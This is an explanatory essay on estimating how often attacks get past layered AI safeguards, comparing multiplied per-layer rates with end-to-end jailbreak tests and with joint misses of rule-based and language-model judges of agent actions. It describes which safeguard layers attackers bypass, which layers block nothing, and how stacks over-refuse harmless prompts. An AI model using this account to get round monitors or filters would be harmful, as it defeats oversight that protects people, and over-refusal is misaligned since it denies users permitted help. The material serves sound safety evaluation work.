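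### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that they would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

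The programs were individually reliable, as six never failed and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently, their published failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs. Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that caused a Virginia program to fail, though independence predicts less than one joint failure for that pair.

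Some of the joint failures came from programmers making the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. But many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs. Similarly, two safeguards with different weaknesses could fail on the same prompt.

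The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of redundant programs, and several of his former students argued that better development methods would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had rarely found identical faults in two programs. Knight and Leveson quote these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They answer that it matters whether programs fail on the same inputs, not whether they contain identical faults, and that they could find no published test of this in the UCLA work. They add that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion as they did, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

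Redundancy still helped. In the original experiment, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed on 0.004%. The group's failure rate was about 17 times lower than a single program's, but more than 30 times higher than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson claimed only that a reliability figure calculated from independence could be far too optimistic, not that redundant programs were useless.

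### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, made a similar comparison for a stack of seven safeguards around a language model. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from Alotaibi and Ahmed's revision of that paper, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

The seven layers were:

- two filters that look for text that doesn't read naturally, one based on how likely the text is and one on unusual tokens
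- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one at an early layer of the network and one at a middle layer
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that judges whether a prompt or an answer is harmful
- a safety instruction added to the prompt
- an aggregator, which alters several copies of the prompt, sees whether most of the responses are refusals, and returns one from the majority.

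The researchers mainly targeted Vicuna-7B, then repeated the work on Llama-2-7B, which refuses far more readily. They used 100 harmful tasks and an automated search for natural-sounding prompts that adapted to the safeguard being tested. They ran this search against each layer alone, four pairs of layers, the whole stack, and the stack without the guard model. They ran each search three times, for 300 attempts per configuration.

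The researchers' composed estimate is an *intersection*, which counts a task as a bypass only if the separate attacks on each layer all succeeded on that task. Unlike multiplication, it therefore accounts for some tasks being easy to get past every layer. The multiplied figures in the table are products of the published single-layer rates.

| Stack | Multiplied | Intersection | Attacked end to end | Best single layer |
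|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, six layers, no guard model | 14% | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Vicuna, both text filters | 53% | 65% | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| Vicuna, both probes | 55% | 67% | 74.7% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna, middle probe and safety instruction | 55% | 67% | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Vicuna, token filter and aggregator | 48% | 59% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
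| Llama-2, six layers, no guard model | – | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

Multiplying the single-layer rates for the six-layer stack predicts a bypass rate of 14%, far below the measured 57.3%. Much of this error arises because each single-layer rate includes the model behind the layer. Each rate therefore also reflects the model's own refusals and the attack's own failures, and multiplying counts these six times. With no safeguards, the attack succeeded in 74% of attempts. Six layers that did nothing would each score 74%, and multiplying those scores would predict a bypass rate of 16% instead of the correct 74%.

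In one of the three repeats, Alotaibi and colleagues sent all 800 prompts from their searches to every layer. The guard model blocked 786, the middle probe 30 and the token filter 7. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none, so removing both would not have changed the stack's results on these prompts. Because both missed every prompt, their misses have a correlation of exactly 1, but this does not show that the two mechanisms share a blind spot. The researchers recommend also running the same prompts on the unprotected model to find out which layers do nothing.

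### Why the intersection was too low

The intersection was much closer to the measured rate than multiplication was, but it was still too low in every comparison with enough bypasses to judge. For the five Vicuna stacks without the guard model, it was 7 to 10 percentage points too low, and it was too low in all 15 separate repeats. On Llama-2, the measured rate was nearly five times the intersection. The seven-layer stack had too few bypasses to tell whether the difference between 1.7% and 2.3% was due to chance.

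The gap may well come partly from layers interacting once they are assembled, as Alotaibi and colleagues suggest, but their own data support a simpler explanation. The attack is random, so two runs succeed on somewhat different tasks even against the same target. Two runs against the unprotected Vicuna had a correlation of 0.62. Each run succeeds on 74% of tasks, but under the exact relation for two layers, both would succeed on only about 67%. Composing two runs against the same bare model would therefore give a figure 7 points too low. The gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points.

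The effect grows with the number of layers. If each task's chance of success follows a beta distribution with the same average and correlation, six runs against the bare model would all succeed on only about 56% of tasks, which is 18 points too low and more than the whole gap for the six-layer stack. The gap therefore establishes that the intersection is a poor guide to the bypass rate, but not that the layers weaken each other. The intersection is a poor guide because it requires six successful searches, while someone attacking the assembled stack needs only one.

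The first version of the paper reported an error in the opposite direction. The intersection predicted a bypass rate of 19% for the stack without the guard model, but a direct attack found no prompt that got past all six layers. Two of the changes since then are known to matter. The researchers set the thresholds on outside data instead of the evaluation data, and they gave every search its own random numbers. In the first version, two layers that blocked nothing could face identical searches, so they could appear to fail together for a reason unrelated to either layer. The reversal shows how much a composed estimate can depend on details that a summary table would leave out.

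### One layer did most of the work

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack did, with a bypass rate of 57.3% against 64.7% for the aggregator alone, but the intersection estimate predicted an improvement more than twice as large. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack was no better than the safety instruction alone.

Only the guard model made a large difference on Vicuna, cutting attack success from 74% to 3%. The researchers detected no further reduction from adding the other six layers. A developer who considered only this attack could sensibly keep the guard model and drop most of the other layers.

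A second attack program makes that choice look less safe. It used a language model to rewrite its prompts based on the target's replies, and it tried a median of 24 candidates per task, compared with 720 for the first program. It succeeded less often than the first program against every other layer, with rates between 7% and 24%, but more often against the guard model, at 19%. Against the guard model, 55 attempts succeeded only with the second program and 6 only with the first. Trying fewer candidates can't explain a better result, so the difference must come from the kind of prompt each program writes.

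Multiplying per-layer figures from different evaluations can greatly underestimate how often attacks get past the whole stack. Multiplying the lower of the two measured rates for each of the seven layers gives one in a million, but the first attack program got past the same seven layers in 7 of 300 attempts.

### False refusals went wrong too

A stack can also refuse harmless prompts, and a developer may try to estimate how often from per-layer results. Any one layer can cause a needless refusal, so the composed estimate is the share of harmless prompts that at least one layer refuses when tested alone. Alotaibi and colleagues ran 100 harmless prompts, written as counterparts to the harmful tasks, through each layer and then through the whole stack. They repeated this with 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection designed to expose needless refusals.

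| False refusals on Vicuna | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Safety instruction alone | 39% | 86% |
| Union of all seven layers | 60% | 90% |
| Predicted if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

On the matched prompts, the union of the per-layer refusals underestimated the stack's refusal rate by 23 points. The assembled stack refused every prompt that any single layer refused, and another 23 that no layer refused alone. Interaction between layers is a much better explanation here than it was for the attacks, because there was no search whose outcome could depend on luck, and the gap was identical in all three repeats. The safety instruction changes what the model reads, the aggregator changes the prompt again, and the probes then examine a model that is responding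 to altered text.

The independence estimate of 81% is close to the measured 83% only by coincidence. It assumes that the layers refuse different prompts, but their refusals overlap a good deal, and refusals from another source make up the difference. For the six-layer stack, the same calculation gives 74%, but the measured rate was 82%.

Together, these figures and the attack results give little reason to prefer the seven-layer stack to the guard model alone. The stack refused about three times as many matched harmless prompts and provided no measurable extra protection against the first attack program. The false refusals on Llama-2 are not evidence of how the layers combine, because the model refused half of the matched prompts even without any safeguards.

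### Rules and judges for agent actions

Yang's comparison covers a different kind of stack, whose layers check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as running a command or changing a file, before the computer carries them out. One layer is a set of 174 hand-written rules that search the text of the action for dangerous patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Yang collected 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed and 180 should only trigger a warning.

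Every layer judged the same actions. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges, which was sensible because 126 of the descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that gave the answer away. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions that should be blocked, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate that both would miss 1.4%, which is close to the 1.3% (7 actions) that both did miss. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, multiplying gives 1.1%, but both missed 5.2% (29 actions), nearly five times the estimate.

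The pattern held across the other combinations. All six pairs of judges showed a statistically significant correlation, but none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge did. Using judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as theirs overlapped with each other.

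### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each had the stack's typical miss rate g:

**n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)**

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Suppose two layers each miss 10%. If their joint miss rate is 1%, n is 2, and the stack performs like two independent layers. At a joint rate of 5%, n is 1.3. At 10%, n is 1, and the second layer adds nothing.

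The table below counts an escalation to a human reviewer as a miss, so its miss rates are slightly higher than those above. The multiplied rates are calculated from Yang's counts.

| Stack | Multiplied | Measured | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 1.5% | 6.3% | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Three Claude judges | 0.28% | 5.7% | 1.46 | 1.13 |
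| All four judges | 0.028% | 3.4% | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and all four judges | 0.004% | 0.36% | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The four judges together catch less than two independent layers would. Adding the rules as a fifth layer cuts the joint miss rate from 3.4% to 0.36%, but that is still about 90 times the estimate from multiplying the five layers' individual miss rates. Only two actions got past all five layers, so the measured rate is very uncertain, but even the lower end of its 95% interval, about 0.04%, is ten times the multiplied estimate. A good result for one pair of layers therefore doesn't make it safe to multiply across the whole stack.

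The last column is needed because n doesn't always fall to 1 when the layers overlap completely. The joint miss rate then equals the better layer's miss rate, so the *floor* is ln(best layer's miss rate) / ln(g). With layers that miss 10% and 80%, the floor is 1.82. A reader who saw only that number might think the stack had nearly two independent layers, even though the weaker one catches nothing that the stronger one misses. Yang had this problem with a simple list of 50 blocked patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Its pairs with the judges scored between 1.91 and 1.97, but their floors were between 1.83 and 1.88, so the scores are very weak evidence about independence.

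The measure also doesn't show how well a stack stops attacks. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks get a perfect score of 2 but still let a quarter of attacks through.

A layer's accuracy when tested alone turned out to be a poor guide to its value in the stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, a 20% reduction. But when Yang added the improved rules to each possible group of three judges, they stopped exactly the same leaked actions as the old rules had. At least one judge in each group was already stopping every harmful action that only the improved rules caught.

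### No correlation found is not independence

A correlation near zero in 560 actions could mean that the layers are independent, or that the sample is too small to detect a dependence. Yang tried to settle this with an *equivalence test*, which passes only if the data rule out any dependence larger than a limit chosen beforehand.

Yang set the limit on the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rules miss an action when the judge misses it, divided by the odds that they miss it when the judge catches it. The ratio is 1 if the rules and the judge miss actions independently. Yang required the whole 90% interval to lie between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs passed. The interval ran from 0.31 to 10 for the rules and GPT-5.5, and from 0.36 to 1.35, just outside the limit, for the best-measured pair. That pair passed when escalations counted as misses, but not after the usual correction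 for running four tests.

A second test only required the correlation φ to be below 0.30, the lowest value in the first version of the study by Alotaibi and colleagues. All four pairs passed, but so did a pair of judges that were clearly not independent, with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang had decided in advance to reject the test if this happened, and did so. No coupling was detected between the rules and the judges. For the pair that jointly missed 1.3%, the 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be almost twice the product of the separate miss rates.

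Yang's scoring of escalations also affected the comparison between layers. GPT-5.5 escalated far more often than the other judges. When escalations counted as caught, adding it to the three Claude judges appeared to stop 21 more harmful actions, but 8 of those were only escalations. Its pairs with the Claude judges also looked more independent than pairs of Claude judges, at 1.40 to 1.57 equivalent layers compared with 1.21 to 1.32. This difference roughly halved when escalations counted as misses, so the scoring rule could affect whether a developer pays for a second supplier.

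### Why the two studies disagree

Alotaibi and colleagues advise against combining per-layer results at all, while Yang found pairs for which multiplication worked. They disagree mostly because they measured different things.

In Yang's stack, every layer reads the same fixed text and none changes it. An action gets past the stack exactly when every layer misses it, so comparing the layers' verdicts on shared actions gives the same answer as running the assembled stack. Multiplying the layers' miss rates can be wrong only if their misses are correlated. For the jailbreak stack, multiplication could also be wrong because the attack searched for new prompts each time, with some randomness, and because two of the layers altered what the model read or how it answered.

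The layers also differed. Yang's rules match patterns in the text, while the judges predict what the action would do, so they plausibly fail on different actions. The jailbreak stack contained a similar mix of text filters and a guard model, but on Vicuna the filters stopped almost none of the prompts that the attack produced, so that result can't show whether they would have complemented the other layers. Where the two studies tested layers of a similar kind, neither found anything close to independence.

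The most important difference is that nobody tried to evade Yang's rules. Someone who had read them could word harmful actions to avoid every pattern. The rules would then miss all of those actions instead of the measured 13.4%, and the stack would be no better than its judge. Yang says that a score near 2 does not protect against an attacker who targets the actions that every layer misses.

The choice of actions may also partly explain the favourable result for rules and judges. The rules and all three collections come from Yang's project, and 473 of the 560 harmful actions are in collections the developers used to improve the rules. Yang therefore also tested the layers on 558 risky shell commands collected by another team. Every layer missed more than half of them. On these commands, the pairs of rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, although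 they still did better than pairs of judges.

The jailbreak study's evidence is narrower than its number of attempts suggests. Both targets are small open-weight models from 2023, the 100 tasks come from one benchmark, and each attack is a single conversation turn. Only one person, a researcher on the study, checked the automated grader. Current commercial stacks have stronger models and purpose-trained filters, and their layers may overlap more or less than those in the study. The method would also be hard to apply to them, because it needs an attack that succeeds often enough to compare layers. Attacks on the seven-layer stack already succeeded too rarely for that on both targets.

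Both studies are most informative at bypass rates far higher than a developer would accept for a dangerous capability. Even with no joint misses, 560 actions would support an upper bound of only about 0.5% on the bypass rate, and 300 attempts would support one of about 1%. Multiplying two layers' miss rates may give the right answer at 1.4%, but that doesn't show it would at 0.01%, where the few attempts that remain may be the ones that defeat every layer. Butler and Finelli made the same point about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

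## Getting a usable estimate from fewer end-to-end tests

An evaluator who can run only a few thousand end-to-end tests has alternatives to multiplying miss rates when estimating a bypass rate near 0.01%. Some methods get more information from each test, and others combine a small end-to-end test with measurements of the separate layers. Each method replaces the assumption that layers fail independently with another assumption, which may or may not be easier to check.

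### Recording every layer's verdict on the same attempts

A deployed stack normally stops at the first layer that blocks an attempt, so its logs have no verdicts from the later layers on that attempt. During a test, the evaluator can switch off the blocking, send every attempt to every layer and record all the verdicts. This takes more compute but no extra attempts. Here is an invented result for two filters and 10,000 attempts.

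| | Filter 2 misses | Filter 2 catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 misses | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Filter 1 catches | 88 | 9,812 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Each filter misses 1% of attempts, so multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but the actual rate is 0.12%, or 12 in 10,000. Filter 2 misses 12% of the attempts that get past filter 1, compared with 1% of attempts overall. An ordinary end-to-end test would find the same 12 joint misses, but it wouldn't show how poorly filter 2 performs on the attempts it is there to catch.

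An evaluator can use the same log to estimate the joint miss rate of any smaller set of filters, and can do so at other thresholds if the log also includes each filter's score. With three or more layers, the attempts that only one layer catches are worth reading, because a slight weakening of that layer would let them through.

However, the table doesn't automatically give a tighter bound. Twelve joint misses in 10,000 attempts give a 95% upper bound of about 0.19%, whether or not we also know that only one filter missed another 176.

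If an input filter stops a prompt, the output filter has nothing to judge, so the evaluator has to let the model answer anyway to get the output filter's verdict. That works when the input filter only passes or blocks prompts, but not when a layer changes the text that later layers judge. A table of separate verdicts would not have predicted the extra false refusals in Alotaibi and colleagues' assembled stack. The evaluator can instead leave on every layer that changes the text and record each filter's verdict on the text that reaches it. The resulting table describes the filters only in that configuration.

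An adaptive attacker still has to face the real stack, with its blocking switched on.

### Estimating the bypass rate in stages

The chain rule suggests another way to save tests, which is to measure each layer's pass rate on the attacks that reach it and then multiply the rates. If each of three layers passes 5% of what reaches it, the bypass rate is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Measuring that rate directly takes far more tests than measuring each 5%.

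The *relative standard error* is the standard error of an estimate divided by the quantity being estimated. For a stage that passes a share p of n independent trials, its square is

**(1 − p) / (n·p)**

With 1,000 trials and a 5% pass rate, the squared relative standard error is 0.019, which makes the relative standard error about 14%. When we multiply independent estimates, their squared relative standard errors approximately add, so three such stages give 0.057, or a relative standard error of about 24%. The 3,000 stage trials therefore seem to give the same precision as about 140,000 direct tests of the whole stack.

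However, the third layer's 1,000 trials must be attempts that the first two layers have already missed. Only 1 attempt in 400 gets that far, so ordinary sampling needs about 400,000 attempts to supply them. Those attempts already amount to a large end-to-end test, which would produce about 50 bypasses and a relative standard error of 14% without stages.

Testing in stages can still save money if the early layers are cheap to run. Suppose it costs $0.001 to generate an attempt and run it through the first two filters, and $0.05 to get the model's answer, run the last filter and grade the result. Screening 400,000 attempts costs $400, and testing the 1,000 that pass costs another $50. Running 140,000 attempts through every step would cost about $7,100 and give a less precise estimate. An end-to-end test saves the same money if the stack stops processing an attempt as soon as a layer blocks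 it. Human red-teaming loses this saving because most of the cost is in writing the attempts. At the $25 per attempt assumed earlier, 400,000 attempts would cost $10 million.

The chain rule requires testing each later layer on attempts from the stated population that have beaten the earlier layers. Old jailbreaks, or prompts that testers wrote for the last layer alone, would give that layer plenty of trials. But using these or any other substitute measures a different share, so the product of the three shares is no longer the bypass rate.

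### Multiplying the survivors

*Multilevel splitting*, a technique from the simulation of rare physical events, makes up for a shortage of cases near the rare event by copying the ones that come closest to it. It requires a score for how close each case comes. A researcher starts with perhaps 1,000 random cases, discards the lower-scoring half, and copies the rest to bring the number back to 1,000. The researcher then changes each copy at random so that it isn't a duplicate, and repeats the process. If each round keeps half the cases, 20 rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of about one in a million. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

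Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to small language models, where the rare event is the model picking one particular next token. Random changes are awkward to make in text, so they fit a simple distribution to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes just before choosing a token) and sample from that. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how well the distribution fits, and some of the sampled activations may not correspond to any possible prompt. They trace their worst underestimates mainly to the fitted distribution, and they call the results diagnostic evidence that isn't a guarantee on its own.

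In a safeguard test, variants of the same surviving attempt would also be related, so they count as fewer independent tests. Suppose 50 attempts survive the first stage of the 5% example and the evaluator makes 20 variants of each. If results for variants of the same attempt have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 variants are equivalent to only 149 independent trials. If the same is true at the third stage, the relative standard error of the final estimate rises from 24% to about 52%. Direct testing would still need about 29,000 attempts to reach that precision, compared with 3,000 trials here.

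The true error would be somewhat larger, because the survivors of the second stage may come from only a few of the original 50 families, which would make the third-stage trials more closely related. The variants must also resemble the attempts that would reach that stage naturally. If the variants are easier or harder to stop than those attempts, the estimate is biased, and adjusting the effective number doesn't correct the bias.

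### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the test and then gives each one less weight. If a case has probability p in the population and probability q in the test, a failure on it counts as p/q of a failure.

Suppose 1% of the attacks in the stated population are of a difficult kind that gets past the stack 1% of the time, and the stack stops all the others. The bypass rate is 0.01%, so 10,000 ordinary tests would produce about one bypass. If the evaluator instead makes half of the 10,000 tests difficult ones, about 50 will get past the stack. Each counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a bypass, so the estimate is still 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 0.01%, but its relative standard error is about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 tests to match that.

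Importance sampling requires the evaluator to know which kinds of attack get through. The other 5,000 tests cover 99% of the population, and even if none of them finds a bypass, the bypass rate on those attacks could be as high as 0.06% at 95% confidence. The true rate for the whole population could therefore be about 0.07%, seven times the estimate. A single bypass among these supposedly easy-to-block attacks would be weighted as 1.98 bypasses and triple the estimate. Importance sampling greatly improves the estimate for the kinds of attack it oversamples but slightly weakens the evidence about the rest.

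Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with extrapolation on transformers with one, two and four network layers. Each method had up to 65,536 model calls to estimate the probability that a random input would make the model choose a given token. These probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton obtained reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

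Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made a target token more likely, then reweighted the results. If the search finds no such input, the estimate is zero, however likely the token really is. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

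The best extrapolation method in "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" splits the model's final internal state into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part across samples. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are valid only if the two parts are independent. The method first makes the parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Multiplying per-layer miss rates similarly assumes that the layers miss independently.

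Importance sampling scored best, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But many of the estimates were zero, which the scoring rule penalizes infinitely. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite at zero. The importance sampling methods often gave zero for the rarest tokens. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, while multilevel splitting had less bias but more scatter. Which of these last two ranked higher depended on how heavily the score penalized underestimates.

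### Rare answers to a single prompt

Newer work uses larger models and realistic outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Ordinary testing often misses such answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 prompts when it answered each one once, always choosing the most probable next token. When 10,000 answers per prompt were sampled at random, 74% of the prompts produced at least one harmful answer.

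The researchers sample answers from a second model that behaves similarly but gives harmful answers more often. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the second. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers per prompt but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

That agreement is good evidence for moderately rare answers, but the reference figures are less reliable for the rarest ones. If one of 10,000 sampled answers is harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. Angell and colleagues also left out the prompts for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

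The method needs the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for a commercial system. It could in principle cover a whole stack if a "failure" meant a harmful answer that every filter missed, but the researchers tested it only on models. Testing one prompt is also not enough, because the probability of a harmful answer could change by several orders of magnitude when the researchers had another model rewrite each prompt 25 times without trying to make it more effective.

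### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain useful information about how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the prompt produces a given behaviour. This probability is very low for most prompts, but the highest value in a set of prompts tends to rise with the size of the set, and the paper forecasts how it grows.

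For an elicitation probability P, they find that −ln P for the most dangerous prompts roughly follows a power law, so it shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If −ln P is 10 for the one-in-100 prompt and 5 for the one-in-1,000 prompt, it would be about 2.5 for the one-in-10,000 prompt.

| Rank of the prompt | −ln P | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
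| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to transformed values for the ten highest-scoring prompts. They tested this on Claude models from 2024, mostly by forecasting the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to make forecasts for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for the most dangerous prompt, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

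These forecasts are good enough to warn a developer about a problem that hasn't appeared yet, but too imprecise to show that a stack meets a target of 0.01%, since a tenfold error could turn a clear pass into a clear failure. The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same population as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and they note that real attackers may.

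Angell and colleagues used their estimates in a similar forecast and report good agreement on unseen prompts. Their test was easier, because the unseen set was only a little more than twice as large as the set used to make the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later identified two assumptions behind the line, and the forecasts can fail if either is wrong. The highest scores must keep following the line well beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that produce the worst scores in use. The second assumption fails if one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that makes a model comply, because a million test prompts would probably include none of that kind, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

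They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They suggest training the model to fail more predictably, which cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. A developer could try this before release, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to assess a finished stack.

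Extrapolation works better when some attacks already succeed. Feng and colleagues, whose model of repeated tries appeared earlier, use 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that attackers will have broken after 1,000. If S is the share broken after n tries, the prediction for N tries is

**1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α**

If 60% of requests have succeeded at least once after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the method predicts 84% after 1,000. The paper reports an average error of 1.66 percentage points in one place and 1.25 in another, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The method estimates α from differences in how often the requests succeed, so it offers little help when none has succeeded.

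### Checking a product with a few hundred tests

A modest end-to-end test can quickly show that the product of the per-layer miss rates is badly wrong, though it can't confirm that the product is exactly right. In the earlier example of two layers that each miss 1% of attempts, the bypass rate is 0.01% if the layers are independent, 0.1% if the second misses a tenth of the attempts that get past the first, and 1% if both miss the same attempts.

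An evaluator who has no reason to prefer any of these can give each a probability of one third, for an expected rate of 0.37%. Clean tests then shift the probabilities towards the lower rates, using the same calculation as with the uniform prior.

| Clean end-to-end tests | Independent (0.01%) | Partial overlap (0.1%) | Complete overlap (1%) | Expected bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.37% |
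| 300 | 55% | 42% | 3% | 0.075% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 29% | 0.003% | 0.036% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 6% | almost 0% | 0.016% |

Three hundred clean end-to-end tests nearly rule out complete overlap and cut the expected rate to a fifth of its earlier value. That is a lot to learn from a small test, and any evaluator who reports a product of per-layer rates should run one. Partial overlap is much harder to exclude. It is more probable after 300 clean tests than before, because they have nearly eliminated the worse alternative, complete overlap. After 1,000 clean tests, it is still nearly as probable as at the start.

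If 1,000 tests produce a single bypass, the probability of independence falls to 20%, the probability of partial overlap rises to 80%, and the expected bypass rate is 0.083%. The evaluator should then stop using the product of the per-layer results, even though the one bypass could still be bad luck.

After 1,000 clean tests, the expected bypass rate is 0.036%, but this is an average over the three possibilities, not an upper bound. There is still a 29% chance that the actual rate is nearly three times as high.

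### When records of the separate layers help

The three-rate example uses only whether each attempt got past the whole stack. An evaluator who also recorded each layer's verdict might hope to learn more from the same attempts. Littlewood and colleagues examined this in their 2002 paper for a two-channel safety system that fails only when both channels fail. They compared *black-box* inference, which uses only the whole system's failures, with *clear-box* inference, which also uses each channel's failures.

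In one example, engineers know from long use that channel A fails on 0.1% of demands and channel B on 0.05%. They consider every joint failure rate from 0 to 0.05% equally likely, so the median before testing is 0.025%. The table shows the median after 10,000 demands.

| Failures in 10,000 demands | Black-box median | Clear-box median |
|---|---|---|
| A fails 10 times, B fails 5 times, never together | 0.007% | 0.005% |
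| The same totals, with 1 joint failure | 0.016% | 0.012% |
| The same totals, with 5 joint failures | 0.038% | 0.044% |
| Neither channel fails | 0.007% | 0.042% |

Channel records help a little in the first row. The channels had 15 chances to fail together and never did, which is better evidence against overlap than a clean record alone. In the third row, every failure of B coincided with a failure of A, so the black-box figure is too optimistic because it doesn't reflect this sign of overlap.

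The lack of joint failures in the first row is evidence against heavy overlap, but it can't distinguish independence from negative correlation. Littlewood and colleagues go further and read it as a sign of negative correlation. They say that independent channels with these totals would be expected to fail together 2.5 times, but that figure is what their prior predicts. Independent channels would be expected to fail together about 0.005 times (10 × 5 / 10,000), so independence also predicts no joint failures.

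In the last row, a perfect record makes the engineers *less* confident in the system than they were before testing. This follows from the assumption that they know each channel's failure rate exactly. If the channels never failed together, about 15 of the 10,000 demands should have made at least one channel fail, compared with about 10 if their failures overlapped completely. A record with no failures is extremely unlikely either way, but about 150 times more likely with complete overlap. An evaluator who sees far fewer misses than the assumed miss rates predict should question those rates before drawing any conclusion about overlap.

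The choice of prior can also remove the benefit entirely. Statisticians often describe beliefs about several outcomes with a *Dirichlet distribution* because it makes the calculation easy. Littlewood and colleagues show that with this prior, clear-box and black-box inference give the same result for the whole system, whatever the individual channels did. Recording every layer's verdict therefore doesn't change the estimated bypass rate for an evaluator who uses this prior.

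### Confidence that layers are no worse than independent

Engineers sometimes estimate each channel's failure rate pessimistically, multiply the rates, and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence between channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) formalize this reasoning in *Conservative Bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 Software-Based System…*. They ask the assessor for the probability that the channels are "not worse than independence", meaning that they fail together no more often than the product of their failure rates. They then assume the worst case in the rest of the calculation.

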